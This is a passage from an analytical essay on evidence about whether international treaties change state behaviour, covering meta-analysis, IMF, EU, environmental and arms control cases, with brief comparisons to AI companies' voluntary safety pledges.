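This measure conflates the size of an effect with the precision of the data. Suppose a trade treaty raises trade by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, and a pollution treaty cuts emissions by 20%, with a standard error of 15 points. The trade treaty gets a Z-statistic of 4 and the pollution treaty gets 1.3, although the pollution treaty may well have achieved far more.

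Trade researchers also tend to have more data. They often study pairs of countries, and 150 countries form 11,175 pairs but produce only 150 human rights records a year. Trade treaties may therefore seem more effective partly because their effects are measured better. Economists still disagree about how much membership of the World Trade Organization increases trade. Their estimates vary depending on which countries they compare, which other trade agreements they account for and whether they include domestic sales.

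### The finding on enforcement

Hoffman and colleagues also compared four features that negotiators can put into a treaty:

- transparency, meaning that members share information;
- oversight, meaning that somebody monitors them;
- complaint procedures;
- enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion.

Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. This supports the enforcement account and is some evidence against the managerial one, which relies heavily on transparency.

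However, the finding rests on very few treaties. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, two of the five environmental treaties in the study had enforcement mechanisms, but none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did. The comparison is between two environmental treaties and 31 others. More studies of the same two treaties would make the estimate look more precise without adding a third case. If those two treaties dealt with easier problems or attracted more willing members, the effect of those differences would be mistaken for an effect of enforcement.

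Hoffman and colleagues claim only that enforcement has the "potential" to improve such treaties, which seems about right. Poirier and Hoffman go further and tell policymakers that future treaties outside trade and finance are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" if they lack enforcement. Two treaties are too few to support such a general conclusion.

More data may be slow to arrive. The Stimson Center's *Options for Strengthening Accountability Mechanisms in Global Environmental Governance* (2025) notes that where environmental agreements have any follow-up mechanisms, these exclude sanctions and are meant to help members.

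The finding is more credible because the team planned to examine enforcement before it had any results. Its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists the comparison. But the protocol groups "naming and shaming" with fines and legal penalties, whereas the later summary gives only financial sanctions and expulsion as examples. Whether naming and shaming counts as enforcement matters a good deal, because the two accounts disagree about how well it works.

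Trade and finance treaties offer a more balanced comparison, because nine of the 20 had enforcement mechanisms. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier says these treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms. A managerial scholar could conclude that shared interests were enough. An enforcement scholar could answer that a country can retaliate against a trading partner by raising its own tariffs, even if the treaty has no clause allowing it. Counting enforcement clauses can't settle this disagreement, because it misses governments' informal punishments.

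### Socialisation and the size of the group

One result in the meta-analysis also supports the managerial side. Studies that measured a treaty's effect from the date of signing found the largest effects. Democracy Without Borders reports much smaller effects from ratification, when a state formally accepts the treaty, and none from entry into force. If legal obligation caused the effects, one would expect them to be largest after entry into force and smallest after signing.

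Hoffman and colleagues attribute the pattern to socialisation, meaning that officials absorb new norms while they negotiate and sign. Chayes and Chayes similarly argued that long negotiations shape what governments want.

Another explanation is that governments sign treaties when they are already changing their policies, so behaviour would improve around the date of signing even if the treaty had no influence. The meta-analysis can't rule this out, and the early improvement may not last. Down To Earth describes one study in which countries were less likely to torture a year after signing the Convention Against Torture, and another in which signatories became more likely to torture.

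The size of the negotiating group may also matter. Poirier and Hoffman found measurable effects from treaties negotiated in economic bodies such as the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and none from those negotiated in UN agencies. They suggest that large groups weaken their treaties to get everyone to agree. But economic bodies mostly produce economic treaties, so it is hard to separate the effect of group size from that of subject matter.

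### Whether signing changes behaviour

The best-known argument over selection concerns Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A member that accepts it promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports, and not to run several exchange rates at once, unless the IMF approves. Members can put off accepting it for years and keep their old restrictions in the meantime. Researchers can therefore compare countries that have accepted the obligation with those that haven't, and compare the same country before and after it accepts.

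In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Simmons found that governments that had accepted Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement were much less likely to restrict payments, even after she accounted for economic conditions. Governments were also more likely to accept Article VIII, and to comply with it, if other countries in their region did. She thought governments worried more about their reputation with investors than about the IMF.

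In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), von Stein challenged the result, arguing that the countries that accepted Article VIII were largely those that would have lifted their restrictions anyway. The IMF had encouraged this pattern in 1960, when its board advised members to remove their restrictions, as far as possible, before accepting the article.

In a made-up example, 50 countries favour open payments and 50 don't. The open countries impose restrictions in 20% of years and the others in 80%, whether or not they sign the treaty. Forty of the open countries sign, along with ten of the others. Signatories then have restrictions in 32% of years and non-signatories in 68%. The difference of 36 percentage points looks like an effect of signing, but it comes entirely from which countries signed.

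If researchers knew which countries favoured open payments, they could compare countries with the same attitude and correctly estimate the treaty's effect as zero. They can measure some signs of this attitude, such as trade levels or past policy, but not a finance minister's private intentions.

Von Stein tried to correct for factors that nobody can observe. She estimated jointly which countries sign and which impose restrictions. Some countries sign even though their measured characteristics suggest they wouldn't. If those countries also had surprisingly few restrictions, she attributed both to some hidden willingness. After this correction, she found that the legal commitment itself had little effect.

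Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. Evidence that willing countries sign first doesn't show that signing has no further effect on them. They also objected that von Stein's method needs strong assumptions about how the hidden factors are distributed and might not reach the right answer even with unlimited data.

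Simmons and Hopkins matched signatories with similar non-signatories before estimating the treaty's effect, so that the result would depend less on the choice of statistical model. Their estimate was again large and close to Simmons's estimate from 2000. But matching can balance only the characteristics that researchers have measured, and von Stein's objection was about unmeasured ones.

*When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren, 2009) addresses part of the problem by examining countries where a later government had different political leanings from the one that accepted Article VIII. If the commitment only reflected the first government's wishes, it should have stopped mattering when those wishes changed. The paper found that it still constrained later governments. This is probably the best evidence in the exchange that a promise can itself affect behavior, and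 it concerns the situation that matters most for AI pledges, in which a party no longer wants what it promised.

### When the worst offenders sign

Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. Vreeland (2008) found that dictatorships that practise torture are more likely to join the Convention Against Torture than dictatorships that don't. He argues that torture is more common where a dictator tolerates other political parties, because those parties produce more opponents to torture. They also have enough influence to win small concessions, such as the dictator signing a treaty.

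In Hollyer and Rosendorff's model (*Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, 2011), an authoritarian government signs the convention and then deliberately violates it to show its opponents how far it will go to stay in power.

In either case, a simple comparison would find more torture among the signatories even if the convention had reduced it somewhat. This could account for some of the harmful effects in the meta-analysis. Both explanations also complicate Chayes and Chayes's claim that insincere signatures are rare, since under either one a government has good reasons to sign a treaty it doesn't intend to keep.

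The same uncertainty applies to AI pledges, because the companies that sign may be the most careful or may have the most to gain from looking careful.

### Capacity and power in the European Union

Simmons distinguishes compliance with a treaty's general rules from compliance with a particular decision by a third party, such as a court. Compliance with decisions is easier to assess because they usually specify who must do what. The drawback is that governments tend to go before an international judge only when they are already willing to make concessions.

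The European Commission, the EU's executive, can take any member government to the EU's Court of Justice. Members range in power from Luxembourg to Germany, but the Commission prosecutes them all in the same court under much the same law. Their records are therefore an unusually good test of whether weak or strong states break the rules more often.

*Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg 2002) describes the EU's "management-enforcement ladder", which starts with help. The EU pays poorer regions to adjust, gives new members extra time and issues guidance on unclear rules. The Commission looks for violations itself but depends mostly on complaints from citizens, companies and others. It first discusses a suspected violation informally with the government, which clears up many misunderstandings.

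If that fails, the Commission sends a formal notice, then a "reasoned opinion" that sets out the legal case, and finally refers the matter to the Court. The Court sides with the Commission about 90% of the time, and since 1993 it has also been able to fine a government that ignores its judgment.

Between 1978 and 2000, the European Commission sent 15,577 formal notices to twelve member states. Only 38% of these cases got as far as a reasoned opinion, and 11% reached the Court. From 1997 to 2000, the Commission proposed fines in 21 cases, at rates of 6,000 to 264,000 euros a day. The Court had to impose a fine in only one case, against Greece, over waste dumping in Crete.

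Tallberg argues that help and penalties work better together than either alone. Clarifying rules and providing money address unintentional violations, so the European Commission can litigate the rest. The prospect of a fine gives governments a reason to take the negotiations that precede litigation seriously. He finds similar patterns in international agreements on trade, the environment and human rights, where help became more effective after members added or improved enforcement.

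The falling numbers are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. A government may settle because it fears a fine, because the Commission has explained the rule, or because a ministry has completed overdue paperwork. The Court could not impose fines for the first fifteen years of the period, so governments that settled then must have had other reasons.

The trend over time doesn't isolate the effect of fines either. During the 1990s, the share of EU directives that member states had written into national law rose from about 90% to 96%. But in that decade the Commission also began to publish members' violations, encouraged more complaints and set up regular negotiations over open cases. The figures also don't measure whether anyone applied the laws in practice, which is much harder to monitor.

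Differences between members are more informative. The table uses Tallberg's figures for eight members and gives yearly averages because Greece joined in 1981 and Portugal in 1986.

| Member | Formal notices, 1978–2000 | Notices per year of membership | Share of cases referred to the Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1,970 | 86 | 20.1% |
| Portugal | 1,230 | 82 | 5.1% |
| Greece | 1,611 | 81 | 12.3% |
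| France | 1,772 | 77 | 13.2% |
| Germany | 1,352 | 59 | 10.1% |
| United Kingdom | 1,125 | 49 | 4.4% |
| Luxembourg | 1,083 | 47 | 12.0% |
| Denmark | 779 | 34 | 2.8% |

Portugal received almost as many notices a year as Italy, but the Commission took a far smaller share of Portugal's cases to court. Portugal was much poorer, and its record suggests it needed time and help. Italy held out more often, possibly because it was better able to resist, although a slow administration would also cause delays.

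Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *Obstinate and Inefficient* (2010), which covers more than 6,300 violations of EU law. They found that politically powerful members broke the law most often, and that small countries with efficient bureaucracies had the best records. Among the powerful members, Germany and the United Kingdom complied much better than France and Italy, which had similar power but less efficient administrations.

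Each account explains part of the record. The managerial account does not easily explain the finding on power, since large states should find it easier to hire the lawyers and inspectors they need. The gap between Germany and Italy is hard to explain by enforcement, because both faced the same penalties. A large AI developer resembles Germany more than Portugal because it has plenty of skilled staff, but its size may also help it withstand pressure.

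### Later evidence from the European Union

Eight post-communist countries joined the EU in 2004. Many had weak administrations, and observers expected them to struggle to comply with EU law. Sedelmeier found in *After Conditionality* (2008) that they complied better than nearly all of the older members in their first four years.

He gives part of the credit to the offices and procedures for adopting EU law that these countries had set up before they joined. They did so while the EU could still refuse to admit them, so the effects of incentive and capacity are hard to separate. The threat of exclusion seems to have led governments to acquire the means to comply, which remained useful after the threat had gone.

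Infringement records, however, include only the violations that the Commission decides to pursue. Kelemen and Pavone showed in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?* (2023) that the Commission opened far fewer cases after 2004. They trace the decline to the Commission's political leaders, who worried that strict enforcement was making governments less willing to support new legislation. Anyone who looked only at the number of cases would have concluded that compliance was improving.

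The Commission's reluctance is a problem because nobody else is likely to do its job. EU governments can sue each other over violations but almost never do. Tallberg explains that they want to avoid the expense, diplomatic awkwardness and risk of retaliation, and would rather leave enforcement to a neutral body. AI companies may be similarly slow to accuse each other, even when they have the expertise to spot a broken promise.

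### Applying the results to AI pledges

Writers on AI policy already cite this research, sometimes imprecisely. Hoffman and colleagues found that trade and finance treaties did well with or without enforcement mechanisms, and their evidence that enforcement helps comes from treaties on other subjects. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) combines these two results, citing the research as finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms.

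A larger difficulty is that the statistics cover binding treaties between states. The White House and Seoul pledges are weaker than any of these treaties because no court can rule on whether a company has kept its pledge. If binding treaties without penalties have mostly had no measurable effect, voluntary pledges are unlikely to do much better.

There are two reasons to be somewhat cautious about that inference. First, if Hoffman and colleagues are right about socialisation, the discussions leading up to a pledge could influence a company even if the pledge has no legal force. Second, companies are easier to punish than states. The EU needed decades to build a system that could fine a government, and Tallberg notes that the system's most effective parts include ordinary national courts, whose rulings governments find very hard to ignore. AI companies are already subject to such courts, so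 a government can add penalties to a voluntary pledge by passing a domestic law.

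## Case histories of environmental treaties

Treaties differ in their members, subjects and penalties at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one feature statistically. It would be fairer to compare two rules that address the same problem and bind the same parties in the same years. *Regime Design Matters* (Mitchell 1994, reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg 2006) comes close to this by comparing two international rules against dumping waste oil at sea. Tanker crews often broke the cheaper rule, while nearly all owners obeyed the more expensive one.

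### Two rules for the same tankers

After a tanker delivers its cargo, some oil clings to the walls of its tanks. Crews used to fill some tanks with seawater as ballast, wash out the others with seawater, and pump the oily mixture overboard. An average voyage left about 300 tons of waste oil, and by the 1970s tankers were putting an estimated million tons a year into the oceans.

From 1978, the first rule limited the oil a tanker could discharge on a voyage to 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity, which meant cutting average discharges by almost 98%. Crews could comply without new equipment by letting the oil and water separate in one tank, draining off the water and loading the next cargo on top of the remaining oil.

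The second rule required owners to install specific equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only ballast water, so the water never touches oil. Crude oil washing uses the cargo itself to clean the cargo tanks, which leaves less oil behind. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both.

| Method | Effect on costs | Who benefited |
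|---|---|---|
| Loading on top of the old oil | Saved almost $15,000 a voyage | Only operators that owned the cargo |
| Crude oil washing | Saved about $9,000 a voyage | Cargo owners and tanker operators |
| Segregated ballast tanks | Cost about $5 million per ship and $1,500 a voyage | Nobody in the business |

The $5 million figure comes from Mitchell's teaching case *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995), which also puts the saving from careful operation a little higher, at $17,000. The article gives a cost of almost $8,000 a voyage for a new tanker that needed both kinds of equipment. Even that may be too low, since $5 million spread over 300 voyages in a thirty-year life is nearly $17,000 a voyage.

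At the end of 1991, 94% of large tankers built before 1980 had the required equipment, as did 98% of newer ones. In 1978, one analyst had predicted that compliance with the requirement for segregated tanks would be "negligible". On cost alone, one would expect owners to resist the equipment rule and crews to follow the discharge limit.

The evidence on discharges is rougher. Industry surveys from 1972 to 1977 found that oil companies' own tankers discharged about three times the limit and independent tankers about thirty times, but the limit had not yet taken effect, and the companies stopped doing the surveys after 1977. The evidence for later years is mainly expert assumptions. The US National Academy of Sciences assumed in 1981 that half the world's tankers were breaking the limit, and in 1989 that 15–20% were. Oil slicks, dead seabirds and admissions by the independent owners also point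 to frequent violations. If the 1989 assumption was right, at least 80% of tankers were complying by then, and the gap in compliance between the two rules was smaller than the early surveys suggest.

Some owners would have bought crude oil washing equipment without the treaty because it saved money. Owners of older tankers could choose which equipment to install, and they put crude oil washing on 89% of their ships but segregated tanks on only 36%. Segregated tanks are a better test of the treaty because they brought owners no profit, yet more than 98% of the ships required to have them complied.

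American pressure explains why governments adopted the equipment rule, since the United States had threatened to impose one of its own. Mitchell doubts that this pressure explains why owners obeyed. The United States built less than 5% of new tankers, registered less than 7% of the fleet and bought less than 20% of the world's oil imports, so owners could have equipped just enough ships to serve American ports.

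### Why owners obeyed the equipment rule

The owner of a tanker making ten trips a year had 300 chances in thirty years to break the discharge limit, usually far out at sea, but only one chance to break the equipment rule, when buying or refitting the ship. Breaking the equipment rule also required a shipyard to build the ship, a classification society (a private body that certifies ships) to approve it, and an insurer to cover it. All of them would know about a missing ballast tank before the ship sailed. A ship with no certificate couldn't get insurance, and an uninsured ship could hardly trade.

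Port inspections provided a second check. In 1982, the maritime authorities of fourteen European states agreed to inspect a quarter of the ships entering their ports each year. Several of these states had voted against requiring segregated tanks but still checked for them, because this added little to the inspections they already made. Port authorities could also detain a ship until its owner fixed the problem. Downs and colleagues quote an estimate from Mitchell's book that each day of detention cost about $20,000.

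Officials who found an oil slick often couldn't tell which ship had left it. If they could, and the slick was on the high seas, they had to send the evidence to the country where the ship was registered. That country earned fees from registrations and risked losing them if it prosecuted. Fewer than 15% of such referrals led to a fine, and the average fine never exceeded $7,000. Inspectors in oil-exporting ports could have caught violators easily, because a tanker that arrived with perfectly clean tanks must have dumped its oil. But those governments had little incentive to inspect, because a strict port would lose business to its neighbours.

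Because ballast tanks were visible, a careful operator could also count on its rivals to have paid for them, even though it knew that many of those rivals were dumping oil to save money. Operators who are willing to comply only if others do need this assurance.

The enforcement account fits the evidence on who broke the discharge limit and why. Crews knew how to comply and needed no equipment. The worst offenders were independent tanker operators, who were paid for the oil they loaded and so lost no money when some was lost on the way. Downs and colleagues therefore claim the case as support for the enforcement account, and argue that inspection would have achieved little without the threat of detention.

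This explanation seems right but incomplete. Few states ever detained a ship, and the treaty did not make reluctant governments more willing to punish violators. It gave legal authority to governments that already wanted to act, and it relied on private companies that had their own reasons to check compliance. Mitchell calls this "coerced compliance", meaning that the system prevents most violations and seldom has to punish anyone. An AI counterpart might be a safety requirement that insurers or data centre operators check before doing business with a developer.

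The equipment figures measure compliance, not effectiveness. Segregated tanks keep ballast water clean whatever the crew does, but washing equipment helps only if the crew uses it.

### Who detects violations

Oil slicks at sea and missing ballast tanks differ in who can notice them and who wants to report them. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai 2002) uses these two differences to explain why monitoring arrangements vary so much between treaties. In this account, the arrangements depend on whether the victims of a violation can easily tell that they were harmed and by whom, and on whether their own government wants to protect them.

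| | Victims can easily identify the violation | Victims can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Their government wants to protect them** | Victims notice and their governments complain, as in trade | The treaty's own staff inspect, as with nuclear materials |
| **Their government doesn't, or is torn** | Victims and campaign groups report, as in human rights | Campaign groups do most of the detecting, as with the environment |

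An exporter knows when a foreign country blocks its goods, and its government will usually take up the case. A secret nuclear programme has no direct effects that other countries would notice, so governments pay the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect. Pollution is as hard to trace as a weapons programme, but governments are less eager for inspections that might reveal violations by their own industries.

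Environmental treaties rely heavily on governments' reports about themselves, which many governments don't send. In a US government survey of seven environmental treaties, only 13 of 57 parties had filed any report in 1990. Campaign groups fill part of the gap. Greenpeace caught Russia dumping low-level nuclear waste in the Sea of Japan and gave the whaling commission evidence of an illegal factory ship from Chile. Dai warns that such groups cover only some countries and cases, and often care more about political effect than about a complete record.

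Copying nuclear inspections into another treaty may not work, because inspections depend on governments wanting to know the results. AI safety commitments look more like the environmental cases than the nuclear ones. People outside a company can't feel the risk from an untested model, and a government that wants protection from foreign models may also want to shield its own developers from scrutiny.

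### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and insulating foam. It is the standard example of a successful environmental treaty. It provides help for countries to comply and allows for punishment if they don't.

If a country misses a target, another party, the treaty's secretariat or the country itself can refer the matter to an Implementation Committee. The committee looks for an explanation and recommends a response to the full meeting of the parties. The parties can offer money and technical help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including trade rights. The committee has little power to investigate. Dai notes that it can only receive, consider and report on submissions.

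Russia was the first serious test of this procedure. In 1995, it announced that it would miss the 1 January 1996 deadline for ending CFC production, and asked for more time. The Soviet economy had collapsed, and Russian factories had no money to convert to substitutes. The other parties supported international aid to Russia, linked the aid to progress and better reporting, and allowed Russia to export the chemicals only to a few neighbouring states. Russia objected to the trade limits. It ended CFC production at the end of 2000, after foreign donors had paid to close the factories.

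Much of this matches the managerial account. Russia gave notice, had a believable excuse and complied once it had help. The export limits also mattered, because without them Russia could have kept supplying CFCs to customers whose own producers had stopped making them. But the factories closed only after the money arrived, so aid probably did more than the trade limits to end production. The case fits Tallberg's finding that help and penalties work well together, but it does not show how much each contributed.

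China presented a different problem. By 2010, countries had reported that they had almost completely stopped making CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam. But in 2018, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, by Montzka and colleagues, reported air samples showing that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly 25%, after 2012, which strongly suggested new production.

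The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11. They said it was cheaper and made better foam than the legal alternatives. A year later, Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace part of the increase (*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, 2019). Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

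China increased its inspections and penalties, and CFC-11 emissions fell quickly. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018–2019* (2021), Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, which is close to the average for 2008–2012. Most of the remaining emissions leak from old foam and equipment.

As the enforcement account predicts, the factories secretly broke a clear rule because it was profitable, and emissions fell after outsiders exposed the violations. The Chinese government's part is harder to judge. It may have struggled to police many small workshops, or local officials may have preferred not to look. The parties asked for data and explanations but did not restrict trade with China, so formal international punishment can't explain the fall in emissions, although embarrassment might.

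As with the Soviet whaling figures, the official reports contained no sign of a violation. But CFC-11 violations are harder to hide than most because the gas escapes into air that anyone can sample. An AI company that skips a safety test releases nothing outsiders can measure in this way.

### Was the protocol shallow?

Downs and colleagues object that the Montreal Protocol proves little about compliance because its initial requirements were easy to meet. They cite the economists Murdoch and Sandler, who concluded that the treaty codified cuts that polluters were already willing to make. Most of the early reductions came before countries had ratified it.

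The usual reply is that the Montreal Protocol came to require much more. In 1987, the parties agreed only to halve CFC production and consumption by the end of the century. In 1990, they agreed to end both by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. They also added other chemicals and created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. Russia's missed deadline and the Chinese foam factories' use of banned CFCs show that by then some states and companies had something to gain from breaking the rules.

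This shows that the treaty didn't stay shallow, but it doesn't support a purely managerial reading. The parties created the noncompliance procedure as they deepened the targets, as Downs and colleagues would expect. The protocol had also restricted trade with countries outside it from the start. The economist Scott Barrett, whose early estimate of small benefits Downs and colleagues also cite, later credited those restrictions with much of the protocol's success in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Countries that stayed out lost access to markets, so they could no longer benefit from other countries' cuts without losing trade.

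Falling costs also helped. A fixed deadline gave chemical companies a reason to develop substitutes, and as substitutes became cheaper, there was less reason to cheat. Climate treaties depend on changes that cost more and affect nearly every industry.

### Kyoto and Paris

The 1992 climate convention only encouraged countries to stabilise their greenhouse gas emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave richer countries binding targets. According to Crossen's *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum* (2003), the parties then wanted a credible way to enforce these targets. They created a committee with one branch to help countries comply and another to enforce the rules. A country that exceeded its limit would have to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. It would also lose the right to sell emission allowances.

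Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to bring its average emissions for 2008–2012 to 6% below the 1990 level. In 2009 its emissions were about 17% above that level. In December 2011, the government announced that Canada would leave the protocol, saying that it would otherwise have to spend about 14 billion Canadian dollars on other countries' allowances. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, just before the 2008–2012 period ended. It was legal, since the protocol let any party leave with a year's notice.

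Lack of capacity is a poor explanation, because Canada was rich and its target was clear. Canada left when keeping the promise became expensive, as the enforcement account predicts. But the case also shows a weakness in the enforcement remedy, because a country could escape Kyoto's main penalty, a stricter limit in the following period, by refusing that limit or leaving. The penalty may have given Canada another reason to leave. Canada's largest trading partner, the United States, had never ratified the protocol and so faced no such limit.

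Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (2016) that all 36 countries that stayed in the protocol complied. Nine of them emitted more than their targets and covered the difference by buying allowances or credits, as the rules permitted. Many former communist countries met their targets easily because their industries had collapsed after 1990. The 100% compliance rate is a clear example of the selection problem because it leaves out Canada and the United States.

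The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target. Each country is legally required to submit a target, renew it every five years and pursue policies aimed at meeting it, but a country that misses its target has not necessarily broken the agreement. A committee monitors the procedural duties, and the agreement requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

Caroline Foster (2024), in *Lessons from the Paris Agreement for International Pandemic Law and Beyond*, defends this model and recommends it for other treaties. She argues that climate change and pandemics threaten every state, so it is rational for each state to do its part, and it mostly needs help to do so. She gives too little attention to free riding. A country can want the world to cut emissions and still prefer that others pay for it. Foster acknowledges that the Paris system has not yet operated long enough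 for anyone to judge its strengths and weaknesses.

Parties to the Paris Agreement were due to submit new climate targets for 2035 by 10 February 2025, but Carbon Brief counted only 13 of 195 that did so on time. Saint Lucia, the Marshall Islands and Zimbabwe met the deadline while China and the European Union missed it, so lack of staff can hardly explain the pattern. The EU's members were still arguing about how much to promise, and others may have been waiting to see what their rivals offered. Most large emitters did announce or submit a target later that year, so the deadline had some effect even though most countries missed it.

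The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected 2.3–2.5°C of warming this century if countries fully met their pledges under the Paris Agreement, and 2.8°C under their existing policies. Countries as a group are therefore not doing enough to meet pledges they wrote themselves. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026, again without a penalty.

Both accounts can explain part of this. Poorer countries make some of their targets conditional on foreign money, and the managerial account fits when that money doesn't come. It fits the large, rich emitters less well. A defender of Paris could fairly reply that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members, as Kyoto did, and that 2.8°C is lower than most projections from before 2015. Cheaper solar power and batteries account for some of that improvement, and nobody can reliably separate their effect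 from the treaty's.

Of these treaties, the Paris Agreement is the most similar to AI companies' safety frameworks, because in both, the party that makes the commitment also decides how demanding it is.

### How the cases were chosen

Scholars picked these few famous treaties after learning how they turned out, and someone with a different argument could pick others. Downs and colleagues point to eleven fisheries commissions with weakly enforced rules that countries often broke. Rich states could have afforded to monitor their fleets but saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen while others ignored the limits. Downs and colleagues also cite an agreement to protect the Mediterranean, which won wide support by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping. Pollution there continued to rise. These examples support their argument, but Downs and colleagues also chose which cases to cite.

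Treaties are also hard to compare with one another because some problems are easier to solve, so one treaty can outperform another without being better designed. For example, CFCs came from relatively few producers, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels. Mitchell's *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* addresses this difficulty.

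The tanker study avoids most of this because both rules dealt with the same oil. But compared with the discharge limit, the equipment rule made violations easier to see, gave owners fewer chances to commit them, required other companies' cooperation to commit them, and carried larger penalties. We can't tell from one comparison which of these differences mattered most, or whether the rule would have worked without one of them.

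## Case histories of arms control treaties

Many arms control promises only require a government not to build something, so a government that breaks one probably could have kept it. A government that misses an environmental target often has a believable excuse, because cutting pollution is expensive and complicated. Arms control treaties also range from those with no inspections to those that stationed foreign inspectors outside missile factories, so they offer some evidence on what inspection adds.

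### Treaties without inspections

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the warships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Each navy announced the size of its own ships, and nobody had the right to check. The sizes in the table come from Downs and colleagues, who use the treaty as an example of deliberate violation.

| Ship | Size | Was it a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga* (United States) | About 36,000 tons, with a limit of 33,000 | Arguable, since the United States relied on a clause allowing 3,000 extra tons for protection against aircraft and submarines |
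| *Atago* (Japan) | 20% above the announced size | Yes |
| *Gorizia* (Italy) | 20% above the announced size | Yes |
| *Yamato* (Japan) | 95% above the announced size, with 18-inch guns instead of 16-inch | No, because Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty |

The battleship *Yamato* has the most striking figures but is a poor example of cheating on a treaty. Japan deceived its rivals about the ship, but it broke no promise to them, because it had given notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

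Some other disputes came from vague wording. The treaty restricted fortifications in the Pacific but did not define "fortification" or "naval base", so it was unclear what Japan could build on the islands it governed there. The cruisers are clearer cases because a navy knows roughly what its own ships weigh.

According to a historian whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from acting on the ones it knew about or suspected. Downs and colleagues infer that American leaders did not want to retaliate, but the historian does not specify what kind of response domestic politics discouraged.

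The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspections. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that administered it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Soviet Union also ran Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff, from 1973 to 1991. The programme stockpiled anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile.

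An early warning of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1979, when anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no means of investigating. They learned the scale of the programme only from defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. Britain and the United States raised the matter privately, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. British and American teams then visited some civilian sites, but Russia never opened its military laboratories to them.

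The managerial account explains very little of this. The convention allows defensive research, which leaves room for argument, but loading smallpox onto a missile clearly falls outside that exception.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that the Biological Weapons Convention failed to detect the programme because it relied on governments to report on themselves. It is unclear whether inspections would have worked. When the United States rejected a proposed inspection protocol in 2001, its ambassador argued that a cheating state could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The United States also worried that inspectors would expose its companies' commercial secrets. AI developers have the same worry about outside auditors.

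### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against nuclear missiles. Because a large radar deep inside a country could help guide such a defence, each side had to place its early-warning radars along its borders, facing outward. In 1983, American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk. It was 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across Siberia.

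The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. Chayes and Chayes consider most American accusations of Soviet cheating in this period arguable, but not this one. They also report that the Soviet Union had built earlier radars up to 400 kilometres from the border, and that some observers suspected it was testing the limits and that American silence encouraged it to go further. If so, tolerating small departures from a rule, as Chayes and Chayes generally recommend, contributed to a larger one in this case.

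The two governments argued about the Krasnoyarsk radar for years, and the United States insisted that the dispute be settled before future arms agreements could progress. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the ABM Treaty and agreed to dismantle it. The treaty stayed in force throughout, and the United States never seriously considered leaving it over the dispute.

Chayes and Chayes take the case as evidence that a treaty can survive a flagrant violation if the parties keep talking. An enforcement scholar would point to the American linkage, which put at risk something the Soviet Union wanted. Both explanations are probably right, and the timing also helped. By 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev was seeking better relations with the West, and the radar was still unfinished, so he lost fairly little by giving it up.

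A smaller dispute fits the managerial account better. An earlier agreement, SALT I, forbade deliberate concealment that would hinder satellite monitoring. The United States nevertheless put opaque shelters over missile silos while it worked on them. The two sides settled the dispute by explicitly banning such shelters in its successor, SALT II.

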